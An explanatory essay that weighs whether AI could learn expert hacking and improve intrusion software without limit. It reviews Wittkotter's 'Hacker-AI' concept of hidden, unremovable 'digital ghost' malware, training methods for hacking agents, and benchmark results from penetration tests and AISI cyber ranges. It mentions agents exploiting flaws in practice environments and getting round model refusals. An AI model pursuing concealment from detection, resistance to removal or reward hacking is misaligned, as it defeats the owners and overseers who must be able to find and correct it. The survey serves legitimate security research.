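# Could an AI learn from expert hackers and improve intrusion software without limit?

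## The claim, its four premises and the terms it uses

Intrusion software is any program that people use to enter, move through or control a computer system without permission. Writing it has long taken skilled people a lot of manual work. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write and run code, and Maschmeyer (2026), writing for Lawfare, notes that hacking groups are using AI. Some people go much further and claim that a machine could acquire the skill of the best security researchers, work without tiring, refine its attack software round after round, and never reach a point where the refinement stops.

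Versions of the idea predate the current models. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) predicted that AI would find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems and exploit them at "unprecedented speed, scale, and scope", though he admitted that this was perhaps a bit of hyperbole. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, he defines a hack broadly as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, so a tax loophole would count. Thacker (2024), in *All About Hackbots*, focused more on computers. He defined a "hackbot" as an automated system that makes meaningful use of AI to find vulnerabilities, and he expected hackbots to outperform humans at some point.

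### Flaws, exploits and intrusions

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone break its security rules. For example, a web form has a vulnerability if a malformed request makes it return other customers' records. An *exploit* is the program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect the owner did not permit. In this example, the exploit is the malformed request. The difference matters when counting them, because one vulnerability can have several exploits and many have none that works reliably.

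A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a *patch*, a change to the code that fixes the flaw. Each system stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch, and some owners take months.

An exploit alone rarely amounts to an intrusion. An attacker usually starts by gathering information about the target (reconnaissance) and then gets a foothold on one machine (initial access), often with a stolen password rather than a software flaw. The attacker then seeks wider rights on that machine (privilege escalation), reaches other machines on the same network (lateral movement) and arranges to keep access after a restart or a change of password (persistence). The goal may be to copy data out or to lock files for ransom. Real intrusions skip some of these stages and repeat others. Skill at one stage does not necessarily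 carry over to the next. Finding a flaw in a program mostly involves reading and testing code, while crossing a company's network unnoticed also takes some judgement about what its staff would find odd.

### The "Hacker-AI" version

Erland Wittkotter, a physicist and inventor who founded a company called ASI-Safety-Lab, developed the idea at length in a series of forum posts. *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* (2022), the first of these, was posted by early November of that year, some weeks before the release of ChatGPT. In his account, the driving force is technically skilled groups who build AI tools to reach their goals faster and with less labour. He did not assume a machine with general intelligence.

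His Hacker-AI would have four abilities. It could find, use or create vulnerabilities and get around a system's access controls. It could steal cryptographic keys and passwords without leaving traces. It could hide its attack software from every method of detection, and it could make itself impossible to remove. In a follow-up dated 7 November 2022, he split this into two types. Type I stays mostly on the attacker's own servers, where it analyses software, finds vulnerabilities and turns them into simple, predictable exploits. Type II runs on other people's machines with administrator rights, stays hidden (he calls such software a "digital ghost") and resists removal by anything the owner installs later. He thought that a country with a Type II system could disable another country's government, and that the first such system might lock out all later ones.

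He had several reasons for thinking this feasible. The central one concerns *reverse engineering*, which means working out what a program does from its compiled machine code, without the source code. People find this slow, largely because compiled code lacks the meaningful names that make source code readable. He argued that a machine doing the whole job by itself doesn't need those names. Hacking can also be treated as a game with rules and a score, because an attack either achieves its goal or fails. Here he relied on "Reward is Enough", a hypothesis from the AI company DeepMind that the pursuit of reward is sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. He would train concealment in the same way, through automatic feedback. He also argued that the attacker has the easier task, because one unknown vulnerability is enough, while the defender has to find and fix them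 all in systems that grow more complex every year.

None of this is experimental evidence. Wittkotter conceded that there was no evidence that a Hacker-AI existed, though in the comments he guessed that someone had started working on one seven or eight years earlier. The closest precedent he cited was a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs automatically attacked unfamiliar software while defending themselves. He recalled that the winner, Mayhem, then came last in a competition against human teams, and he was a little disappointed that it had not found more. He said he had limited experience of reverse engineering.

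The case for Type I is sounder than the case for Type II because Type I needs only software to study and a way to tell whether an exploit worked. Type II also needs perfect concealment. A commenter objected that no attacker can hide from every detector in the world, and Maschmeyer holds that AI excels at detection but struggles with deception.

Wittkotter wrote in *Safe Development of Hacker-AI Countermeasures*, a later post in the series, that zero-days are expensive because people find them by hand. He said experts would therefore have grounds to treat the threat as real if the people building defences came under many more attacks, each with a different zero-day.

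Wittkotter gave the claim one of its fullest statements, but he was more careful about limits than his tone suggests and stopped short of saying that improvement has none. The follow-up of November 2022 says that only the target computers could set a limit, since some future version of Hacker-AI will find whatever vulnerability a system has. But it also predicts that rival countries will end up at much the same plateau. *Safe Development of Hacker-AI Countermeasures* credits Hacker-AI with "self-improving capabilities" and pairs it with smart human operators. Wittkotter also wondered whether vulnerabilities are like bad moves in chess, and whether hacking is a finite game, in which someone could remove them all, or an infinite one. He suspected that complex software has too many possibilities for anyone to remove every vulnerability.

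### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the full claim needs four premises:

1. A machine can acquire the skill of an expert attacker.
2. It can apply that skill tirelessly and in many copies.
3. Each round of its work makes the next round better.
4. Nothing stops the series.

Researchers can test the premise about skill by giving the AI and human experts the same tasks and comparing their results. The premise can be true for some stages of an intrusion and false for others.

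The premise that an AI can work tirelessly in many copies seems the safest of the four, since software doesn't sleep and anyone with enough hardware can run more of it. But a thousand copies that all make the same mistake are no better than one, so the gain from adding copies depends on how much their attempts differ and on whether anything can pick out the attempt that worked.

The premise that each round improves the next requires a way to store the lessons of one round in a form the next can use. A program that starts every task with a blank memory can work for a year without improving. The stored lessons must also be correct.

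The last premise is the hardest to establish because it requires that no obstacle ever stop the improvement. A single lasting obstacle, such as the price of computing or a shortage of flaws to exploit, would make it false. Even then, improvement could stop far above the level of the best human attackers, which would still be an emergency for everyone who runs a computer.

### Three meanings of "without limit"

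People who say that a process improves without limit may mean that it will eventually pass any standard of performance, however high. They may mean that it never slows down, so each round brings at least as large a gain as the one before. Or they may mean that it continues without humans supplying ideas, corrections or new targets.

One of these can hold without the others. Suppose that an attack program succeeds against half of a very large collection of test machines, and that each automatic revision repairs half of the remaining failures. The success rate is then 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on. After *n* rounds, counting the initial version as the first, it is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. Every round improves on the last without human help, but the rate has a ceiling of 100%, which it never reaches, and each gain is half the size of the one before it.

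Slowing down doesn't always imply a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes every number, but it takes 12,367 terms to reach 10 and about 272 million to reach 20. An attacker whose skill grew like that would hardly improve in practice, even though its skill would have no limit in theory. If the gains never shrink and the rounds never end, the total must pass every level.

The success rate on the test machines cannot exceed 100%, however much the underlying skill improves, so a curve that flattens near 100% may only mean that the test has become too easy. Finding out whether the skill itself has levelled off requires a harder test.

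### Agents, checks and targets

A language model by itself takes in and produces text in units called *tokens*, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and developers measure and price its use in tokens. It becomes an *agent* when it works in steps, issuing a command to a tool, reading the result and choosing what to do next. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that makes this possible. It gives the model tools, stores its notes and sets how the work is organised, for instance by having one copy of the model plan while others carry out parts of the plan. Thacker wrote in 2024 that models could already hack autonomously "given the right setup", and that setup was largely the scaffold.

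An agent that makes many attempts needs to know which ones succeeded, and a *verifier* is a check that reports this automatically. The *capture-the-flag task*, a type of puzzle that human hackers have long used for training and competition, has a built-in verifier. The organisers hide a string of characters inside a vulnerable program or machine, and producing the string proves that the attack worked. Researchers who let an agent try a task several times often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A *cyber range* is larger than a capture-the-flag task and simulates a network of computers on which people or agents can practise several stages of an intrusion.

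Puzzles and ranges are *resettable* targets (research papers say "non-stateful"), meaning that their operator can return them to their starting state or copy them, so a failed attempt uses only computing power. A program that an attacker has downloaded to a private machine is resettable too. A hospital's live network is not, because a failed attempt there may crash a server, lock an account or alert the staff, and the attacker can't undo that. Type I of Hacker-AI works mostly on resettable targets, while Type II has to succeed on live ones. To narrow this gap, Wittkotter suggested first simulating an attack's effects on a virtual machine under the attacker's control. How well that works depends on how closely the simulation matches the real target, including defences that the attacker may know nothing about.

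### What it is that improves

"It gets better" can refer to four different things. The smallest is a single attack program. In an afternoon, an agent can revise one exploit until it works on more versions of the target or fails less often. But the gain is narrow, and a patch may undo it.

The scaffold is the next candidate for improvement. Better tools, a better division of labour among copies or more complete notes from past attempts can help against many targets. Because a scaffold is ordinary code and text, an agent may be able to edit its own without changing the underlying model.

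Changing the model itself means changing its *weights*, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to input. This takes specialised hardware, suitable training data and access to the weights. Anyone with the hardware and data can do it to an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the weights. For other models, access depends on the company that holds them, which may sell further training as a service but normally keeps the weights private.

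The last candidate is the research that produces new models, meaning the experiments, training methods and computing plans used to develop a more capable successor. If AI systems did this work well, each generation could help build the next one faster, so improvement would speed up. This research is by far the most expensive of the four candidates and the furthest from hacking, because it consists largely of running experiments on very large computers.

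Wittkotter imagined an organisation building the "next iteration of Hacker-AI", which could involve any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. An agent that rewrites an exploit forty times until it works has improved the exploit, but it will start its next job with the same skill as before unless somebody stores what it learned in notes, in the scaffold or in the weights.

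## How a model acquires the skill of expert hackers

Developers can change a model's weights by training it on text, then on records of solved tasks, or by letting it practise on tasks with a verifier. They can also leave the weights unchanged and give the agent a workflow written by experts or a library to consult. These methods transfer different parts of what an expert knows.

### Reading what experts have published

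*Pre-training* teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. The parts useful for hacking include source code, security advisories (public notices that describe a vulnerability) and write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved capture-the-flag tasks. Predicting the next line of a good write-up requires some of the knowledge its author used. A model therefore learns the names of tools, common types of flaw and standard ways to exploit them without anyone labelling the text.

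*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how capable this can make a small model. The researchers tested privilege escalation on Linux, where an agent starts with an ordinary account and has to gain full control of the machine. The benchmark had 12 scenarios, each run ten times. In each run, the agent had 20 rounds, each made up of one model response and the commands in it. To succeed, it had to read a secret that only the administrator account can open. Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model small enough for one consumer graphics card, succeeded in 40.8% of runs before the researchers trained it. Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times as large, reached 80.8% without their training.

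The small model didn't use its knowledge reliably, though. When the team repeated the test with different instructions, Qwen3 4B succeeded in 42.1% of runs with the detailed version and 21.7% with the shortest. After further training, it succeeded in 88.3% to 91.7% of runs, depending on the version. The training probably helped in part by making the model more reliable at using what it already knew.

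Published write-ups also tend to describe the path that worked and skip the hours spent on paths that didn't. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write whole hacking sessions in a single pass, and the sessions were similarly too neat, with little of the trial and error that real work involves. Pre-training text also stops at a certain date, so the model knows nothing about vulnerabilities published later.

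Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that removing exploits from a model's training text would not remove the ability to hack, because many attacks come from reasoning about a system and not from remembered examples. The Cyber-Zero experiments complicate this a little. A 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had specially trained to repair software solved 12.7% of a set of competition tasks, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version of the repair model solved none, mainly because it no longer followed instructions properly. That looks like damage from narrow training, so the results are little evidence about whether programming skill helps with hacking.

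### Copying solved tasks

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an agent, each example is a record of a session, containing what the agent saw, how it reasoned and which commands it issued. A stronger model, the teacher, often produces the records. Training then adjusts the learner's weights to maximise

Σ log π(a | s)

where *s* is everything in the session so far, *a* is what the teacher did next, and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner would do the same. The sum runs over every step of every record. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the attack succeeds, so success only matters if somebody throws out the failed records first.

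For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues started with 6,188 write-ups of past competitions. They had no working copies of the target machines, so one model played the competitor while another imitated the computer's terminal. The terminal model had the write-up and could give a hint when the competitor got stuck. The team kept the sessions that ended with the right answer and passed several other checks. No real program ran, so some of the simulated output may have been wrong.

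Largely the same researchers took the opposite approach in a second project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt 658 old challenges as working programs in isolated containers. Two teacher models attempted the challenges, sometimes with a human write-up as a hint, and the researchers later deleted the hints from the record. The teachers solved 274 challenges, and the researchers kept at most two successful sessions for each.

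| Experiment | Starting model | Training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated sessions | 323 competition tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 486 real sessions | the same 323 tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Normann and colleagues, imitation | Qwen3 4B | 2,000 real sessions | 12 privilege-escalation scenarios | 40.8% | 79.2% |
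| Normann and colleagues, practice | Qwen3 4B after imitation | 300 steps of scored practice | the same 12 scenarios | 79.2% | 93.3% |

Newer models do far better on some of these competition tasks, so the gains are more informative than the totals. CTF-Dojo came within 1.5 points of Cyber-Zero with about a twentieth of the records, which Zhuo and colleagues credit to running the challenges rather than simulating them. A result in Cyber-Zero supports this explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4% of the high-school tasks before this training and 58.2% after training on only a tenth of the simulated challenges. The same model solved 71.4% after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 real sessions.

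A model can sometimes outperform the teacher it learns from. The larger CTF-Dojo model scored 31.9%, slightly above the 30.3% scored by its better teacher, DeepSeek-V3. It was trained only on records of successful sessions, some of which had help from human write-ups, so it copied its teachers at their best. Its lead came from the high-school and university tasks. On the 40 professional tasks, it solved 17.5%, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 27.5%.

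Filtering can't produce an example of something no teacher managed to do, so the learner had nothing to copy for the 384 challenges that both CTF-Dojo teachers failed. The records also cover only situations the teachers got into. If a learner has a 5% chance at each step of entering a situation that no record covers, its chance of getting through 20 steps without doing so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Once it is in such a situation, it has no example of how to get back, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too.

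The content of the records also affects how well the learner performs. Normann and colleagues compared teachers that worked out each scenario for themselves with teachers that had seen the solution. When the records included the teachers' full reasoning, learners that copied the uninformed teachers scored 73.2% on a separate set of generated machines, while those that copied the informed teachers scored 65.2%. An informed teacher may go straight to the right file for reasons the learner can't see. When the uninformed teachers' records contained only their actions, learners scored 56.4%.

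### Following an expert's procedure

Experts can also write their way of working into the scaffold. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach through three systems, including PentestGPT and CAI. PentestGPT (2023) kept a written tree of everything the tester had tried and learned, because the models of the time lost track of long jobs. It had separate modules for planning, writing commands and summarising results, but a person still ran the commands. CAI (2025) let specialised agents run the tools themselves and hand work to one another.

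The newest of the three, G-CTR (2026), adds game theory, the mathematics of choosing a strategy against an opponent who is also choosing one. A language model reads the logs and draws a graph of possible attack routes. An ordinary algorithm then calculates an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither attacker nor defender can do better by changing only their own. The system adds a short summary of this to the agent's instructions. In 44 tests on a cyber range, this raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9% and cut the cost per success from $0.32 to $0.12.

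Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see these systems as steps towards "cybersecurity superintelligence", by which they mean AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually all cyber disciplines under real-world constraints. They argue that agents already work at expert speed or faster, that the best human professionals stand out by thinking several moves ahead of an opponent, and that explicit game theory can make up for language models' weakness at this. The argument has some merit, because doubling the success rate without retraining the model is a large gain, and an agent that can run an exact calculation with a tool doesn't have to learn to do it unaided.

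But those tests compared an agent that had the game-theoretic summary with one that lacked it, so they can't show that the agent reasons better than people do. More than half of its attempts still failed. CAI also took longer than humans on cryptography and on exploiting compiled programs, according to the group's own figures. Fifteen of the 17 authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and its own family of security models and has a clear commercial interest in the conclusion. Much of the evidence concerns those products.

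A workflow passes on the order in which experts do things and how they divide the work, but not what they would do in a situation its author never foresaw. Zhuo and colleagues similarly criticize most current security agents for depending on fixed pipelines and not accumulating experience from one job to the next.

### Looking things up

Retrieval gives the agent a library to search while it works. This is the easiest way to give it information about a vulnerability that became public after its training ended, because the weights don't have to change. Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) added such a library to an existing agent in *CRAKEN*. Their system breaks the task into questions, fetches documents, writes a hint from them and checks that the documents support the hint before passing it on. They tested it on 200 university-level competition tasks and left write-ups from that competition out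 of the library.

With 1,298 write-ups to search, the best version using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 22% of the tasks, up from 19%, a gain of six tasks. It did worse with other libraries, solving 17.5% with a collection of code snippets, 16.0% with ready-made attack payloads and 15.5% with all three collections together. In the standard version of the system, two of the five models Shao and colleagues tried also did slightly worse with the write-ups than without them. These differences are a few tasks each, so chance could account for some of them.

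One plausible explanation for the pattern is that a write-up includes the reasons a method suited the target, while a payload by itself doesn't. The agent also did worse, at 17%, when hints from the library went to the part of the system that plans the attack instead of the part that carries it out. Written knowledge seems to help more with the details of a step than with deciding which step to take. Even a good library is hard to use well, since 72.7% of the hints CRAKEN generated failed its own check.

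### From workflows to practice

Zhuo and colleagues describe three stages in the development of hacking agents. *Knowledge models* are trained on a lot of security text and can analyse a problem. In February 2026 the team considered them mature and widely available. *Workflow agents* follow a procedure that experts designed, and by then they could solve competition tasks and find less critical vulnerabilities. *Trained agents* would learn by working in security environments, with the goal of finding zero-days. The team called this stage underexplored.

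They expect agents to move to the trained stage because software repair systems did. Early repair systems ran a model through a fixed cycle of searching, patching and testing. Once researchers had enough environments in which tests could check a repair, they began training models to make repairs without the fixed cycle. The team argues that cyber ranges could provide such environments for hacking, since a test can check whether an exploit triggers the vulnerability.

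The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, which uses a score instead of the teacher's record. The agent attempts a task several times, and a verifier gives each attempt a score *R*. Training then maximises the expected score E[*R*] over the agent's own attempts by making the actions in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Normann and colleagues set *R* to +1 if the agent gained control of the machine and −1 if it didn't, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for a quick success and a small penalty for malformed commands.

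Practice avoids both weaknesses of imitation. The agent practises in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to recover from them. And because the score doesn't depend on what any teacher did, training reinforces any method that works, including ones no teacher used, so the agent can become better than its teachers.

However, a model needs some skill before it can learn from practice. If an agent's chance of success is *p*, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. For *p* = 0.2 this is 83%, but for *p* = 0.001 it is under 1%, and eight identical failures don't show which actions were better. So Normann and colleagues first used imitation to bring the model to a useful level. The electronics company Xiaomi discards any task on which all attempts succeed or all fail, as it explains in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of its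 latest models.

In the privilege-escalation experiment, the small model scored 79.2% on the benchmark after imitation, and practice raised its score to 93.3%. That was still below the 99.2% scored by its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights take up about 20 times as much space. The experiment therefore supports the part of the argument about learning to recover, but does not test the part about overtaking a teacher, at least for a learner of comparable size.

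Normann and colleagues deliberately kept one type of weakness, an escape from a container to its host machine, out of all the training. On the scenario with that weakness, the trained model succeeded in two of ten runs, compared with every run on the other 11 scenarios. It usually identified the weakness but couldn't complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all ten runs of the escape scenario without any of this training, so broad knowledge from pre-training probably matters a lot, and practice may mostly strengthen abilities a model already partly has.

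Longer training didn't help either. Success on the training machines stayed high while success on unfamiliar machines fell, whichever scoring rule the team used. It fell most when agents earned a bonus for finishing in few rounds, from a peak of 90% to 75% at the end of training. Those agents often tried a familiar exploit before looking for any sign that it would work.

Until recently, few researchers had used reinforcement learning or learning from preferences for security agents. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) reports that a survey of more than 160 papers on these agents found only eight that used either method. The paper also warns that agents trained purely by reinforcement learning transfer poorly from one network layout to another.

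The scale of training is growing quickly. Training in the privilege-escalation experiment cost about $121, while Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. Security was one of four kinds of task in Xiaomi's training, and each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. The company reports steady gains on its own security benchmark. Mixing many kinds of task might reduce the overfitting seen in the small model, but an in-house benchmark is weak evidence for that.

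### Why a board game is easier to practise

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move and who has won, so a computer that has them can simulate the game completely. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. It practised against itself and beat the strongest programs of the time. Because its opponent was always at its own level, the practice never became too easy or too hard.

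Wittkotter treated hacking as a game with a score. The comparison works fairly well for a single downloaded program, because the program behaves on a private machine much as it would elsewhere and so serves as its own simulator. Somebody still has to set it up. Zhuo and colleagues report that preparing one old challenge by hand can take an expert an hour, while their automatic pipeline needed about half a second. They also found four errors in the archive they used.

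A model can also learn the wrong thing from a simulator that never changes. CTF-Dojo randomised details such as file locations and added irrelevant code, which raised the number of challenges that DeepSeek-V3 solved within four attempts from 156 to 217. Some of that gain may have come from replacing broken set-ups, a problem that doesn't arise in chess.

Networks are harder to simulate than programs because the builder has to decide what goes in them. Normann and colleagues generated practice machines from ten templates, each for one kind of weakness, and the container escape shows what happened with a kind that no template covered. Zhuo and colleagues found that the benchmarks of early 2026 left out whole parts of real attacks, including chaining several exploits and controlling captured machines remotely. They also warn that an agent will exploit a flaw in the practice environment if that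 is easier than solving the task. A real company also has staff who notice odd behaviour and change things in response, and an agent trained against a poor simulation of them would learn to beat the simulation rather than real staff.

### Unwritten judgement and secret methods

Some expert knowledge never appears in training text. An experienced tester may look at a large program and pick out the few parts worth examining, yet be unable to explain the choice fully. The privilege-escalation experiment suggests that a model can learn some of this judgement when its training records include the reasoning behind each action. But those records came from a model that writes out its reasoning as it works. Human experts rarely do this, and having them narrate thousands of sessions would be slow and expensive. Zhuo and colleagues note that even labelling vulnerabilities and malicious programs takes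 far more expertise than labelling photographs.

An agent could get round this through practice, by developing its own sense of where to look, as AlphaZero did with chess positions. But it will only develop the judgement that its score rewards. Every machine in the privilege-escalation benchmark had a weakness, so the agent never had to decide that a target was secure and move on. The score also didn't penalise attracting attention, so the agent had no reason to learn stealth.

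A model can't learn secret methods by copying. Zhuo and colleagues note that data on complex real-world attacks is hard to get, partly because releasing it may raise ethical problems. Intelligence agencies also classify their techniques. But a technique works because of how software behaves, so an agent that can study the same software may discover it independently. Practising elsewhere won't teach the agent facts about a particular target, such as how a ministry has arranged its network or which employee would question a strange login. It has to learn those from the target itself, where a mistake can give it away.

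## How current systems compare with human experts

A live network tests more of an expert's skill than a set of puzzles does, but running an agent on one is risky, and researchers have seldom done it. Most tests compare the agent only with an estimate of how long an expert would need.

### Ten professionals and an agent

The most direct comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025), in which ten security professionals and several AI agents carried out the same *penetration test*, an attack that a system's owner authorises to find its weaknesses. The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Participants started with the access of an ordinary student. The professionals received $2,000 each and could actively work for up to ten hours over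 four days.

The team built a new agent, ARTEMIS, for the trial. One model supervised up to eight sub-agents at once and assigned their tasks, while a separate component checked findings before ARTEMIS submitted them. ARTEMIS also periodically summarised its progress and cleared its memory, which let it work for 16 hours. The team scored the first ten. One version ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

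Lin and colleagues scored every participant with the formula

total score = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

where *Wᵢ* is the severity of finding *i*, from 1 for a minor point to 8 for a critical vulnerability, and *TCᵢ* is its technical difficulty. For a vulnerability that the participant exploited, *TCᵢ* is the difficulty of detecting it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. For one that the participant only confirmed, the team subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding it. This rewards hard exploits more than an ordinary penetration test would, since a client usually wants to hear first about the easy ones.

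| Participant | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
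| CyAgent (a simpler scaffold), GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. The mixed version's rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it also came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. The professional who won had scouted the network from outside before the trial's clock started, so their lead over ARTEMIS may slightly overstate the difference in ability.

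The three GPT-5 rows show how much the scaffold matters on a long job. On Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 did about as well in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent (45.9%), but on the university network its score in ARTEMIS was nearly three times its score in CyAgent.

The agent, ARTEMIS, made different mistakes from the professionals. It reported that it had logged in to a system when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave control of Windows machines through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported lesser problems on the same system. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional managed to exploit. Modern browsers would not load the server's page, but the agent didn't need a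 browser.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it mainly had trouble recognising a promising weakness rather than exploiting it. Experts find that kind of judgement hard to write down.

The trial's best-known figure, $18 an hour, is the cost of the GPT-5 version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the team gives for a professional. Attacking was easier than usual for both the people and the agents, because the university's IT staff knew about the trial and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so the professionals may have missed some deeper findings in ten hours. With ten people and one run of each agent, the ranking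 could easily change if the trial were repeated.

Still, ARTEMIS was a surprise. But Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills*, which reported on the trial that month, described fully autonomous AI cyberattacks as "out of reach" because attacks still needed specialised tools, human operators or tricks to get round a model's refusals.

### Short tasks and The Last Ones

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that says it began in 2023. It tested more than 30 advanced systems in roughly its first two years. AISI uses 95 narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking weak cryptography, and cyber ranges that cover a whole attack.

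No model could solve AISI's expert-level narrow tasks before April 2025 (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). In AISI's tests a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6% (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI estimated that a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, roughly 70 times as long (Digital Today).

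AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take human experts around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

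A model can do well on separate tasks and still rarely complete an attack, because small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need about a 96% chance of success at each one to finish three runs in ten, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.3. Real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry many of them, so the figure is only a rough guide.

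Other successes followed within weeks. In AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, the model finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce the difference between three and six.

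The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. AISI says the builders of its ranges in that period arranged the vulnerabilities in a sequence for the agent to follow. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. The institute said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems.

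### Industrial equipment

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, though it stalled in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment. By May, the newer version had solved it in three of ten attempts.

In October, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported a test with physical machinery. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory network standing in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The firm told its AI models the network's boundaries but gave them no technical documents. The models achieved all eight goals, including taking control of the arm and moving it, though a person had to approve any physical action first. One run went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone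 in just over 16 minutes.

The models used mostly ordinary methods, relying on default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, as a skilled engineer might. A single run saved time by combining work that used to take several specialists days. Few people know office networks, industrial protocols and exploit writing equally well, so this is good evidence of the models' breadth, but weak evidence that they could invent something an expert wouldn't have thought of.

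### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, comes closer to testing that. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it and published the results on 1 December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

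The simulated company keeps its office, management and research systems in three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and each machine runs automatic protection against attack software. The agent starts on its own machine with a connection to the network but no account, and there is no internet connection. It must obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker could use to take control of the research systems. AISI judged success by comparing the agent's answer with the correct value.

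AISI gave the agents this goal and no hints, and had deliberately planted no route to it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI made all of these measurements itself. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens.

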